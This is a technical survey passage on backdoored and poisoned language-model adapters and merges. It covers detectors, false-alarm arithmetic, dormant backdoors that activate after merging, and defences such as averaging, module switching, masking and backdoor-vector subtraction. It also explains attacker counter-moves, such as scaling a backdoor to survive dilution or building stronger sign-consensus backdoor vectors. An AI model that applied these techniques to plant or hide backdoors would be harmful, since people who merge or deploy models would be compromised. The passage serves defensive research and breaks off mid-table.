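$$s = \operatorname{std}_{\,i=1,\dots,196}\left(\frac{\lVert \Delta W_i\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}\right)$$

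The numerator is the Frobenius norm of the change to matrix *i*, and the denominator uses that matrix's two dimensions. In units of 10⁻⁴, the four clean adapters had values from 1.024 to 1.052, and the 30 poisoned ones had values from 1.062 to 1.119. The measure therefore separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones, including those with weak backdoors that the behavioural detector missed when it had no RFC citations.

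The gap between the groups is small, though. Lelle describes it as about an order of magnitude relative to the spread of the clean adapters, but in the published figures it is 0.010, about a third of that spread (0.028), so a few more clean adapters might well have closed it.

It is also unclear whether the statistic measures the backdoor. Lelle trained one adapter each with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few to produce a working backdoor, and they scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113. All three scored higher than every clean adapter, and two scored higher than the average for adapters with 15 poisoned examples. The statistic may reflect slightly inconsistent training data, which many harmless adapters also have.

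The two studies differ on what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues rely partly on how concentrated the change is in a few patterns. Lelle found that measures of concentration did little better than chance, with AUCs mostly between 0.52 and 0.64, and concluded that a backdoor shows up as a larger change spread over many matrices. Both may be right about their own adapters, since the base models, tasks and layers differed, but a hub cannot know which description will fit a new upload.

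Lelle's tests on other base models support the same conclusion. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC of the best statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.645, because the random seed used in training changed the statistic more than the poisoning did. Larger models weren't harder to attack. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 96% of triggered inputs at 7B and on 31% at 1.5B. The table compares Lelle's two detectors, with thresholds that flag none of the clean adapters in the group used to set them.

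| Test | Behavioural detector | Weight detector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, phrases include RFC citations | Caught 30 of 30 | Caught 30 of 30 |
| Qwen 1.5B, no RFC citations | Caught 25 or 26 of 30 | Same result, as it uses no phrases |
| Qwen 7B | Caught 6 of 6 with the 1.5B threshold | Caught 9 of 19 with the best statistic for this model |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Caught 3 of 3 with the 1.5B threshold | Original statistic near chance (AUC 0.56); others separated 3 poisoned from 3 clean |
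| Work per adapter | About 1,260 model runs | Under a second on an ordinary processor |

The last Llama result is weak evidence because each group had only three adapters. Any one statistic had a 1 in 10 chance of separating the groups perfectly by luck, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from. The weight threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 caught nothing at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32, although a tester can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file.

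Lelle concludes that the behavioural detector is the one that carries over to new models. That is fair, but the test phrases for Qwen 7B included RFC citations, and many of those for Llama began with "per", so neither test shows that the detector would find an unfamiliar trigger on a new model. The weight detector works without a guess about the trigger, but it requires a new set of clean and poisoned adapters for each base model. Anyone who has the resources to run both detectors should probably do so.

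### How much an alarm means

Even an excellent detector will mostly flag honest models if malicious ones are rare. Suppose that 1 adapter in 1,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of honest adapters. Among 100,000 adapters, it flags all 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 100 of the 1,099 flagged adapters, or about 9%, are malicious. In general,

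$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

where *p* is the share of adapters that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest adapters that it flags. The 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. If the true share were 1 in 10,000, about 1% of the flagged adapters would be malicious.

The detector in the original example would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 honest adapters with no false alarms, and even a 1% rate takes about 300. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 for each base model, and Lelle set the thresholds with four. Even perfect separation in samples this small doesn't show whether a hub's alarms would be worth acting on. An AUC like BAIT's doesn't show this either, because it doesn't give the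 false-alarm rate at any particular threshold.

Flagging an adapter only when two detectors agree could reduce false alarms. If each detector caught every malicious adapter and had a 1% false-alarm rate, and their false alarms were independent, about 91% of the alarms would be correct. Lelle's combined detector instead flags an adapter if either test is positive, which catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms.

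False alarms are much less of a problem for someone merging only a few models. If they check five honest adapters with a 1% false-alarm rate, they have about a 5% chance of flagging at least one, and they can replace any that are flagged. A hub that blocked every flagged upload would wrongly block about ten honest contributors for each malicious one. It would do better to use the alarm to choose which uploads get a slower, more careful test.

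### Models close to the edge of safe behaviour

These checks offer little protection against a dormant contribution. But Chen and colleagues' geometric account suggests looking for models that are only just safe.

On that account, a dormant model lies no further from the boundary of the safe region than ρ, the most that the merge can shift its weights. The proof is short. If the rest of the merge adds a shift ν to the upload's weights θ, a straight line from the safe θ to the unsafe θ + ν must cross the boundary somewhere, and the crossing point can't be further from θ than the end of the line is:

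$$d(\theta,\ \text{boundary}) \le \lVert \nu \rVert \le \rho$$

A tester could slightly change an uploaded model's weights, or merge the model with a few trusted ones as a trial, and see whether it becomes unsafe.

However, a model within ρ of the boundary need not be malicious. Chen and colleagues describe the region where dormant models lie as "extremely fragile", but they prove only that these models are no farther from the boundary than the merge shift, which may be large. If refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, many honest but weakly aligned models may be just as close.

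In a supplementary experiment, Chen and colleagues merged up to seven Qwen models at full strength, compared with at most three in their main tests. Each model complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests alone, but the seven-model merge complied with 92.5% of them, without any trigger. They attribute this to interference between the models. However, one of the seven was malicious and they didn't repeat the merge without it, so they can't rule out that it caused the increase.

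Adding random noise to a model's weights is also a poor way to test how it will behave after a merge. In a model with *d* weights, a random shift of length ρ typically moves the model only about ρ/√*d* in any one chosen direction. With 8 billion weights, that is about 1/89,000 of the shift's length. If one particular direction leads to unsafe behaviour, random noise the size of a merge will barely move the model along it. Adding task vectors from real fine-tunes should be a more realistic test.

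Some evidence on checks of this kind comes from earlier work, cited by Chen and colleagues, that used weight perturbation to detect backdoors in text classifiers with fixed outputs. Chen and colleagues also altered the weights of their own dormant models, but as attempted repairs and comparisons with merging rather than as checks.

Rounding the dormant Llama model's weights to 8-bit numbers raised its attack success rate from 0% to 91.7% with the trigger and to 72.5% without it, so an ordinary static test of the rounded model would have caught the backdoor. But light fine-tuning of the dormant model on 1,000 instruction-following examples left the rate below 1%. Fine-tuning the dormant Qwen model on 200 safety examples raised its rate to 95.8% with the trigger but left it at 0% without, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the backdoor. Removing the smallest 10% of the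 Qwen model's weights didn't expose the backdoor either, although it stopped the backdoor from appearing in later merges.

None of these experiments included honest models as controls. Rounding may also weaken the refusals of some honest fine-tunes, which would make the 72.5% less useful as a warning. Rounding a few hundred honest models and running a static test on each would take little compute and would give the false-alarm rate that any hub would need.

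Trial merges can make a malicious model look good. Chen and colleagues merged Llama coding and multilingual models with and without their dormant model, which they presented as a safety specialist. The merge scored 73.8% for safety on HarmBench without the dormant model and 83.3% with it, so a tester who ran only that comparison would have recommended the malicious model.

BEAT, the backdoor detector that worked on Chen and colleagues' merged models, wouldn't help check the trial merge either. It distinguishes triggered inputs from ordinary ones, and half of the inputs in their test contained the trigger. Someone running a trial merge wouldn't have any triggered inputs to give it.

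Trial merges should work better against attacks that need no trigger, if the tester happens to include the right partner. Ding's colluding adapters looked harmless when combined with an unrelated coding adapter. The most informative trial uses the same models, merge rule and coefficients as the planned merge, which makes it a test of the finished model.

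## Weakening backdoors through the merge

A merger who can't find a backdoor may still be able to weaken it, because merging mixes the malicious model with others. Suppose the malicious task vector is the sum of a useful part *u*, which provides the advertised skill, and a backdoor part *b*. Averaging that model with *N* − 1 honest ones gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{N}(u + b) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=2}^{N} u_i$$

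Averaging *N* models reduces the backdoor part *b* to *b*/*N*, so a tenth of it remains when *N* is 10. The useful part *u* shrinks by the same factor, so averaging helps only if the other models supply the same skill. If all *N* models do the same job and their useful parts are nearly equal, the merged model is approximately θ_base + *u* + *b*/*N*, which keeps the whole skill. If ten models do ten different jobs, every skill also drops to a tenth of its strength, and raising the coefficients to recover the skills strengthens the backdoor too.

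A malicious contributor can counteract this weakening. If *K* of the *N* models carry the same backdoor, *K*/*N* of it remains. A contributor who expects a four-model average can also make *b* four times as large before uploading, and the merge then shrinks it back to its original size. Norm clipping, which caps the length of a task vector, defends against this scaling. The arithmetic also assumes that the backdoor works before the merge, which isn't true of a dormant contribution such as SMOKE.

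A model's behaviour can change abruptly at a threshold, so the attack success rate may not fall to 1/*N* of its original value when the merge keeps 1/*N* of the backdoor part. Only experiments can show the effect of dilution.

### Averaging models that do the same job

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) say in *Here's a Free Lunch* that they were the first to propose merging to clean a backdoored model. They use the plain average described above. It needs no training data, retraining or knowledge of the trigger, but the models must share an architecture and do the same task.

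Their main test used BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to be classified as positive or negative. They trained five backdoored models, each with a different kind of trigger, by poisoning 20% of the training data. The attack success rate is the share of triggered sentences that a model labels "negative", as the attacker intends.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models and the clean one averaged | Clean model alone |
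|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words such as "cf" (BadNet) | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An inserted sentence (InsertSent) | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| An unusual sentence structure (Syntactic) | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Chosen synonyms (LWS) | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words associated with the target label (BITE) | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column gives the clean model's scores as a baseline. A clean model has no backdoor, but it can still misclassify a sentence if rewriting it to include the trigger damages its meaning. The 47.5% for BITE is high, but only 6 points above the clean model's score. Merging all six models lowered the average attack success rate from 95.0% to 23.1%, compared with 18.4% for the clean model. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was about 93%, slightly higher than that of the separate backdoored models.

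The clean model contributed little to this weakening. Averaging only the five backdoored models gave rates between 4.0% and 48.6%, at most about 5 points worse for any trigger than when the clean model was included. So weakening the backdoors doesn't require a trustworthy model, provided that the untrustworthy ones have different backdoors.

The choice of partner matters a great deal when only two models are merged. Arora and colleagues averaged the rare-word model with each of three clean models trained on reviews from other sources. This halved the backdoor's strength, but its attack success rate was still 99.5% with the IMDB film-review model, 84.8% with the Yelp model and 78.0% with the Amazon model. Averaging all four models cut the backdoor to a quarter of its strength and lowered the success rate to 13.1%, but also reduced accuracy by about 1.5 points.

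Longer training can also help a backdoor survive merging, and it takes an attacker almost no extra effort. In one two-model merge, the backdoored model had trained for nine passes over its data and the clean one for three, and the attack success rate after averaging was 67.3%. Arora and colleagues also sampled 200 of the 729 possible six-model merges with mixed training lengths. Their attack success rates stayed close to the clean model's, so larger merges seem much less sensitive to differences in training length.

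Unlike most later work in this area, Arora and colleagues also tested models that generate text. They took backdoored models from a 2023 backdoor-detection competition. These models produced a malicious string in response to 98.5% of triggered prompts, and averaging with one clean model cut that to 2.0%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the averaged model scored 55.5%, compared with 50.0% for the backdoored model and 61.8% for the clean one. In a second experiment, a trigger phrase made a model judge text to be positive, and averaging reduced its success rate from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model. A third backdoor inserted mentions of McDonald's into only 3.4% of answers before averaging, so the fall to 0.2% is little evidence that averaging works.

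These results are encouraging, but each comes from a merge with a single clean model, and none of the backdoors switched off refusals or was designed to survive a merge. BadMerging, which came out later the same year, was designed to survive merging and did so even in an eight-model merge.

### Taking whole modules from different models

Averaging works best with several models for one task, but someone merging models may have only two. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) proposes a merge for that case. It builds the new model from whole modules, taking some from one model and the rest from the other, without any averaging.

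A module here is one weight matrix in a transformer layer. Each layer has six: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block, and the input and output matrices of the feed-forward block. RoBERTa-large, the main test model, has 24 layers and therefore 144 modules. The idea is that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's label that runs through several modules, and that two backdoored models will rarely have it in the same place. Replacing some of those modules with the other model's should break the shortcut, while the ordinary skill should survive because both models have it.

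Li, Arora and colleagues support this with a theorem about a two-layer linear network, and the proof is short. Call the layers W₁ and W₂, and let models *i* and *j* differ from the pretrained network by small changes ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. For an input *x*, define

$$a = W_2(\Delta W_1^j - \Delta W_1^i)x, \qquad c = (\Delta W_2^j - \Delta W_2^i)W_1x$$

The averaged model's output is ½‖*a* + *c*‖ from each parent's output, so the two distances add up to ‖*a* + *c*‖. If a model instead takes its first layer from *i* and its second from *j*, its output is ‖*c*‖ from *i*'s and ‖*a*‖ from *j*'s, for a total of ‖*a*‖ + ‖*c*‖. By the triangle inequality, this total is at least ‖*a* + *c*‖. For example, if *a* and *c* are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 4, the distances add up to 5 for the averaged model and 7 for the switched model.

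The theorem covers only the sum of the two distances, so a switched model can lie closer to one parent than the averaged model does. The parents are also useful as well as backdoored, so distance from them doesn't necessarily make a model safe. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one switched model over another, since taking the first layer from *j* and the second from *i* gives the same total, but that choice matters a lot in the experiments.

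For a real network the method has three stages. It first searches for a pattern, an assignment of every module to one of the source models, that scores well on

$$F(s) = -A_{\text{intra}} - A_{\text{cons}} - A_{\text{res}} - B_{\text{bal}} + R_{\text{div}}$$

The first three terms count places where connected modules come from the same model: within a layer, between one layer and the next, and along the residual connections that carry information past layers. The penalty for a residual connection halves with each additional layer it spans. B_bal penalises taking more modules of any type from one model than from another, and R_div rewards variety among the layers. An evolutionary search repeatedly alters the better patterns and discards the worse ones. The search took 2.6 hours on an ordinary processor for two models. Because it uses only their architecture, the same pattern works for any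 pair of models with that architecture.

The second stage builds the candidates. Two models give two candidates, because each model can take either role in the pattern. The last stage uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to pick one candidate. For each class, it constructs an artificial input that drives the models toward that class. It treats the class whose artificial input looks least like real examples as the attacker's likely target. It then keeps the candidate whose internal response to clean examples is furthest from its response to that artificial input.

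The table gives the average attack success rate on SST-2 for merges of two models. "Syntactic" is the same kind of trigger as in the earlier table. All the merged models had 95.7% to 96.7% accuracy on ordinary reviews.

| Models merged | TIES | Averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet + InsertSent | 52.9% | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| BadNet + LWS | 77.1% | 62.2% | 40.4% |
| BadNet + Syntactic | 63.6% | 46.4% | 34.1% |
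| InsertSent + LWS | 50.3% | 29.2% | 25.8% |
| InsertSent + Syntactic | 38.3% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| LWS + Syntactic | 66.8% | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| Clean + BadNet | 69.2% | 39.3% | 12.2% |
| Clean + InsertSent | 9.0% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Clean + LWS | 60.7% | 43.3% | 39.0% |
| Clean + Syntactic | 30.0% | 24.9% | 25.5% |

Module switching was clearly better than averaging against the rare-word trigger and otherwise about the same or slightly better. TIES was worse than averaging in every row, probably because it leaves small and outvoted changes out of its averages, so they don't dilute a large backdoor change. Arora and colleagues had found almost no difference between TIES and averaging with six models, so the added risk from TIES may be greatest in small merges.

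Much of the improvement over averaging comes from the selection stage. Across the six pairs of backdoored models, the mean attack success rate was 40.2% with averaging, 37.2% for the two switched candidates, and 32.4% for the selected ones. Switching accounts for 3 points of the gain, and choosing the better candidate for nearly 5. For BadNet + LWS, the selected candidate had a rate of 40.4% and the rejected one 72.4%, which is worse than plain averaging. Someone without clean examples to guide the selection might end up with the worse candidate.

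Switching's advantage over averaging nearly disappeared with a third model. Over the four possible combinations of three backdoored models, the mean rate was 14.3% for averaging and 13.8% for switching. When only 1% of the training data was poisoned, switching did worse than averaging on BadNet + InsertSent, with a rate of 50.9% compared with 42.8%. Results on two other text datasets were mixed. For topic classification of news articles, switching cut the rate for clean + InsertSent from 56.6% to 16.6% but raised it for clean + Syntactic from 36.4% to 48.0%.

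Switching works better than averaging when several models share a backdoor. Averaging two BadNet models with two InsertSent models gave 31.9%, the same as averaging one of each, as the *K*/*N* rule predicts. Switching among the four gave 20.5%.

Li, Arora and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the switching pattern and retrained only the modules that it would keep. They then defended with two different patterns, found by rerunning the search with other random seeds. The attack success rate was 14.3% with one and 31.5% with the other, compared with 34.5% for averaging. This shows that someone merging models can recover by changing the pattern, but it does not show how the original pattern would have fared. The experiment also leaves out a harder test, in which the attacker expects switching in general and trains a backdoor to work under many random patterns.

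As in the text experiments, switching weakened backdoors more than averaging did in the image experiments. For one pair of backdoored vision transformers, the attack success rate was 18.5% after switching and 39.5% after averaging, compared with about 10% for a clean model. All these results come from classifiers. Li, Arora and colleagues say that backdoors in generative models work differently and leave them to future work.

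### Masking the weights that carry the backdoor

People usually merge models to combine different skills, so each skill may come from only one contributor. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studied this case with six fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Each copy classified one kind of image, and two of them, for land-use scenes and satellite photographs, had backdoors.

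In backdoor succession, a backdoor survives in the merged model on the malicious contributor's own task. In backdoor transfer, it also affects tasks whose models were clean.

Backdoor succession was severe after plain averaging. The merged model still gave triggered images in the two backdoored tasks the attacker's label 93.1% of the time, although each model had a coefficient of only one-sixth. Accuracy on those tasks also remained fairly high, at 79.0%, so one-sixth of a task vector was enough to preserve both the backdoor and much of the skill.

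The clearest example of transfer is a clean model that reads house numbers, whose attack success rate rose from 36.2% alone to 73.2% after averaging. Some of that increase may come from a general loss of ability, because the same merge reduced accuracy on house numbers from 96.3% to 66.0%, and a weaker classifier makes more mistakes of every kind.

Defence-Aware Merging (DAM) tries to find the weights that carry the backdoor and return them to their pretrained values. It needs the fine-tuned models, a base model that the person merging them trusts, and unlabelled images from each task, but not the trigger, the target label or knowledge of which models are malicious.

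Two masks control how much of each task vector survives. A mask has a number between 0 and 1 for every weight, and a 0 resets that weight to its value in the base model. One mask, M₁, handles interference between tasks, and the other, M₂, handles backdoors. The method chooses them to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\theta(M_1),\, D_i\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(M_1 \odot M_2),\, D_i + \Delta_i\big)\Big]$$

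where θ(M) is the model merged from task vectors with mask M applied, D_i is the set of images for task *i*, and Δ_i is a single disturbance added to all of them. The symbol ⊙ means that the masks multiply each other weight by weight, and α sets how much safety counts relative to performance. The loss 𝓛 is entropy, which is high when the model is undecided between labels and low when it is confident.

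Each round of training works as follows:

1. Apply the masks to the task vectors, rescale what remains and merge.
2. Adjust the merge coefficients to make the merged model more confident on ordinary images.
3. Adjust each Δ_i to imitate an unknown trigger, on the assumption that one disturbance can reproduce the effect of many triggers.
4. Adjust the masks using the loss on both the ordinary and the disturbed images.

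Yang and colleagues describe this as alternating between two masks, but to simplify the computation they used a single mask with both losses.

The stated objective also has a problem, because entropy measures confidence rather than correctness. A merged model that confidently put every disturbed image in the attacker's class would have a low loss, so the second term doesn't directly penalise a working backdoor. The method may still help indirectly, but the objective isn't a convincing reason to expect it to.

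The results are modest. The table covers merges of six models, two of them backdoored. Fisher merging weights each parameter by its estimated importance, AdaMerging learns merging coefficients from unlabelled images, and Concrete AM extends AdaMerging with a mask to reduce task interference.

| Merge rule | Accuracy, all six tasks | ASR, two backdoored tasks | ASR, all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
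| Plain averaging | 71.5% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Fisher merging | 76.3% | 59.6% | 38.9% |
| AdaMerging, layer by layer | 85.5% | 73.2% | 37.1% |
| Concrete AM, layer by layer | 85.9% | 70.8% | 37.7% |
| DAM | 85.2% | 64.5% | 35.8% |
| Separate clean models, no merge | 91.2% | 33.2% | 24.8% |

Most of DAM's improvement over plain averaging comes from using a better merge rule. AdaMerging, which has no backdoor defence, lowers the overall attack success rate by almost 17 points, and DAM lowers it by about 1 more. DAM's advantage is larger with four backdoored models, where its rate is 36.1%, compared with 40.7% for AdaMerging and 44.8% for Concrete AM. Its accuracy there is within a point of both.

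Even so, the backdoor in the satellite model worked on 85.6% of triggered images after DAM, which is too high to be considered safe. DAM also did not solve backdoor transfer. The attack success rate on house numbers was 47.1% with DAM, higher than the 38.2% with AdaMerging.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that adding clean models is a simpler remedy. When they added one for each of the two backdoored tasks, DAM's overall rate fell from 35.8% to 24.5%, about the same as for separate clean models. Averaging the models for the same task, as Arora and colleagues had proposed, gave a rate of 29.5%. If a second, independent model exists for each important skill, adding it may therefore protect someone merging models more than a sophisticated search for bad weights.

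Yang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about DAM. They did combine the defence with BadMerging, and the overall attack success rate rose by only about 1 point. But BadMerging predates DAM, so it wasn't designed to evade it. The 1-point rise is also an average over six tasks, and the increase could have been much larger on one of them.

### Subtracting an estimated backdoor

If a task vector contains a backdoor part, a merger who could estimate that part could subtract it. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define a backdoor vector as the difference between two models fine-tuned for the same task, one with a backdoor and one without:

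$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

This estimates *b* in the dilution formula, but noisily, because two training runs on the same data also differ by chance. Adding the vector to a clean model installs the backdoor. As the vector's coefficient grows, the attack success rate rises steeply while ordinary accuracy hardly changes.

A merger doesn't have the attacker's clean model and can't compute the attacker's vector. Injection Backdoor Vector Subtraction uses a substitute. The merger picks any dataset, trains one clean model and one with a simple backdoor of their own (a white square in the image, for example), and subtracts a multiple of the difference:

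$$\theta_{\text{defended}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \lambda\,\text{BV}_{\text{own}}$$

The cost is two fine-tunes of the base model. The merger needn't know the attacker's dataset, trigger or target label.

To explain why removing a white-square backdoor might also affect a different one, Pawlak and colleagues start with how BadMerging makes its trigger. A traditional backdoor uses a fixed pattern that a model responds to only after being trained to. BadMerging's attacker instead optimises a small image patch against the public base model to find one that the model is already vulnerable to. They call this an inherent trigger. Honest fine-tunes start from the same base and are likely to share some of the weakness, which would help explain why adding honest models does so little to dilute the attack. Attacks that exploit the same weaknesses should also change the weights in similar directions.

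The cosine between two backdoor vectors measures their similarity, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.60 to 0.72 between BadMerging vectors, depending on the dataset. The comparison that matters for the defence is between a BadMerging vector and a vector for a fixed pattern, where the cosine was 0.50 to 0.67.

Those values are high for vectors with millions of entries, but they don't guarantee that subtraction will remove the backdoor. Subtracting the best multiple of a vector whose cosine with the attacker's change is *c* leaves √(1 − *c*²) of the change's original length. That is about 86% at a cosine of 0.50 and 75% at 0.67, so most of the change would remain. The subtraction could still work if it removes the part that matters for behaviour. Some of the similarity may also be unrelated to backdoors. Two vectors computed by subtracting the same clean model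 share that model's random variation, which alone could produce a cosine near 0.5.

Pawlak and colleagues report that the defence still works when the merger knows nothing about the attack. They tested it on CLIP image classifiers, mainly in merges of models for one task. An attacker who knew the defence could reproduce the merger's white-square vector and train a backdoor that overlaps with it as little as possible, or add the vector to the upload in advance to cancel the subtraction. Keeping the pattern and dataset secret would make both attacks harder, but perhaps not by much if all such vectors really are similar.

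The same framework also helps attackers. The researchers combined several backdoor vectors into a sparser, stronger one by keeping only the entries whose signs agreed in all of them. They then merged one model containing it with nine clean ones, each at a coefficient of 0.1. The sign-based version was the strongest attack in seven of eight comparisons, and it let even a simple fixed-pattern backdoor survive the merge. Merging ten models for the same task is about the best case for dilution, so dilution offers little security against a contributor who has prepared for it.

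Linear Feature Path Minimization, from ICML 2026, adds a corrective vector to the merge, chosen by its effect on the network's internal activations (its feature space). DiffSafeMerge, from August 2026, is a related defence for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Its evaluation included an attacker who knew the objective that the defence optimises. Success against such an attacker would be stronger evidence than success on another fixed benchmark, but it would still be weak evidence about a chat model's refusals, because a diffusion model doesn't write an answer token by token.

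### From class labels to chat models

Some of these methods would need redesigning before anyone could apply them to a chat model. Module switching selects its candidate based on which class the attacker is likely targeting, and DAM measures how confidently a model chooses among a fixed set of labels. A chat model has no short list of classes, and a backdoor that disables refusals has no single target output, which was also the difficulty for BAIT. The switching pattern would still apply to any pair of models with the same architecture, but without the selection stage it was only slightly better than averaging.

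Subtraction doesn't depend on labels, so it could also be tested on chat models. A merger could fine-tune a chat model to comply with harmful requests whenever a harmless-looking phrase appears, train a clean copy, and subtract the difference between the two from a merge. Comparing how often the merged model complies with triggered harmful requests with and without the subtraction would show whether backdoors against refusals share a direction, as BadMerging's image triggers seem to. The merger would also need to check whether the model refuses ordinary requests more often, since subtracting a vector that promotes compliance could make it refuse too much.

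## Merge rules that preserve refusals

A merged model with no backdoor can still be unsafe if it has stopped refusing harmful requests. The usual merge rules do nothing to prevent this. Several research groups have designed rules that protect refusals, either by adjusting how much of each task vector goes into the merge or by leaving out the parts that seem to weaken them.

### Whether safe models can merge into an unsafe one

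In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merge rules and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. Including one unsafe model can therefore make the merged model highly unsafe.

Later papers disagree about what this result shows. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, write that merged models can be highly misaligned "even when each component model is individually safe". Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, attribute the harm to merging a misaligned model with aligned ones. The second reading is correct, because Hammoud and colleagues found that merging propagates misalignment, which requires at least one of the merged models to be misaligned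 already. Ma, Shi and colleagues summarise the result as skill models degrading an aligned model's safety, without mentioning that the merge included a misaligned model.

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a merge of this kind. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 21.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and a coding model built on the same base complied with 61.3%. Merging the two gave 38.0% with task arithmetic and 45.0% with TIES, both between the parents' rates.

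There is little evidence on merging models that are each safe alone and have not been tampered with, but it is mostly reassuring. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) covers all ten pairs of five task-specific Llama 2 models, and the merged models' static attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench stayed near zero. Li and colleagues produced unsafe merges from models that mostly refused when tested alone, but they had altered those models to cause this.

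A merged model can be less safe than any of its parents. In Ma, Liu and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 54.8% for a chat model, 46.0% for a maths model and 62.0% for their TIES merge. On SORRY-Bench, a second set of harmful requests, the parents scored 53.1% and 69.6% and the merge 79.8%. Someone merging models therefore can't treat the worst parent's score as an upper limit. These results don't show that safe models can merge into unsafe ones, because neither parent was safe.

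### Letting safety data set the coefficients

Some merge rules already use data to choose their coefficients. They try different values, measure the merged model's error on examples of each task, and keep the values with the lowest total. Hammoud and colleagues generate synthetic examples for safety as well as for each domain, and add both to this optimisation. In outline, the merger solves

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda}\Big[\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(\lambda), D_i\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(\lambda), D_{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

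where θ(λ) is the model merged with coefficients λ, D_i is the data for task *i*, and D_safe is the safety data. Alignment becomes one more skill to maximise.

Suppose someone merges in a single maths model that also weakens refusals, using coefficient λ. Let the maths error be (1 − λ)² and the safety error λ². With maths data alone, the best coefficient is 1, which gives the most maths skill and the weakest refusals. With both maths and safety data, it is 0.5, a compromise because the coefficient scales both the useful and the harmful parts of the task vector. With several models, the optimisation can do better by giving an unsafe model a small coefficient and taking the same skill from a safer one.

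Hammoud and colleagues report that this produced models with both domain expertise and alignment. But as Ma, Shi and colleagues point out, whoever merges the models has to repeat the optimisation for every merge, and the evidence of safety comes from a static test, Llama Guard's ratings of answers to fixed prompts. The safety data also protects only against behaviour that it brings out. The Qwen merges that contained the dormant SMOKE model refused every request that lacked the trigger, so plain harmful requests would have given an optimiser no signal to reduce that model's coefficient.

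In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues propose a simpler method, MergeAlign. It treats alignment as a separate task vector and interpolates between that vector and a domain expert's. They found that this made the expert safer and preserved its usefulness.

### Keeping only selected weights

LED-Merging (location, election and disjoint merging) decides weight by weight which changes to keep, so it can in principle keep a coding model's skill and drop its other changes. Its base is a raw pretrained model, so alignment is one of the task vectors.

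The location step scores how much each weight matters for a task. It needs a small dataset of questions and answers for every task, including safety. The score is

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big|\,\theta \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\,\big|$$

where 𝓛(x) is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and ∇𝓛 is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Multiplying a weight by its gradient gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02, for example, scores 0.01. The merger computes these scores for the fine-tuned model and again for the base model on the same data, and keeps the top-scoring share *r* in each.

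The election step keeps a weight only if it made both lists:

$$T_i = N_i \cap N_{\text{base}}$$

Here each *N* is the list for the model named in its subscript. Ma, Liu and colleagues found that this worked better than the other ways of combining the lists that they tested. The requirement is slightly odd for safety, since a weight that mattered little in the pretrained model may have become important for refusals only during alignment training, and the election would discard it.

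The disjoint step then removes any weight that more than one task has elected. If safety elected weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and maths elected 3, 5 and 6, weight 3 would go back to its base value, and safety and maths would keep three and two weights respectively. The merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \tau_i \odot m_i$$

where the mask *m*ᵢ is 1 for the weights that task *i* still holds and 0 everywhere else. No training is necessary, but the merger has to run gradients through every fine-tuned model and choose a share *r* for each. Ma, Liu and colleagues chose theirs by grid search.

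The disjoint step doesn't favour safety, because it drops contested weights for safety as well as for the other tasks. The protection probably comes from the masks on the other models. If fine-tuning a coding model weakened its refusals through weights that matter little for coding, the mask returns those weights to their base values. If those weights also matter for coding, the mask keeps the changes and the refusals stay weakened.

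The table shows some of the results on Llama-3-8B. Model Stock is an older rule that averages the models and then moves the average back toward the base. How far it moves depends on the angles between the models' task vectors.

| Models and merge rule | HarmBench ASR | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 21.5% | 81.1% | 1.0% |
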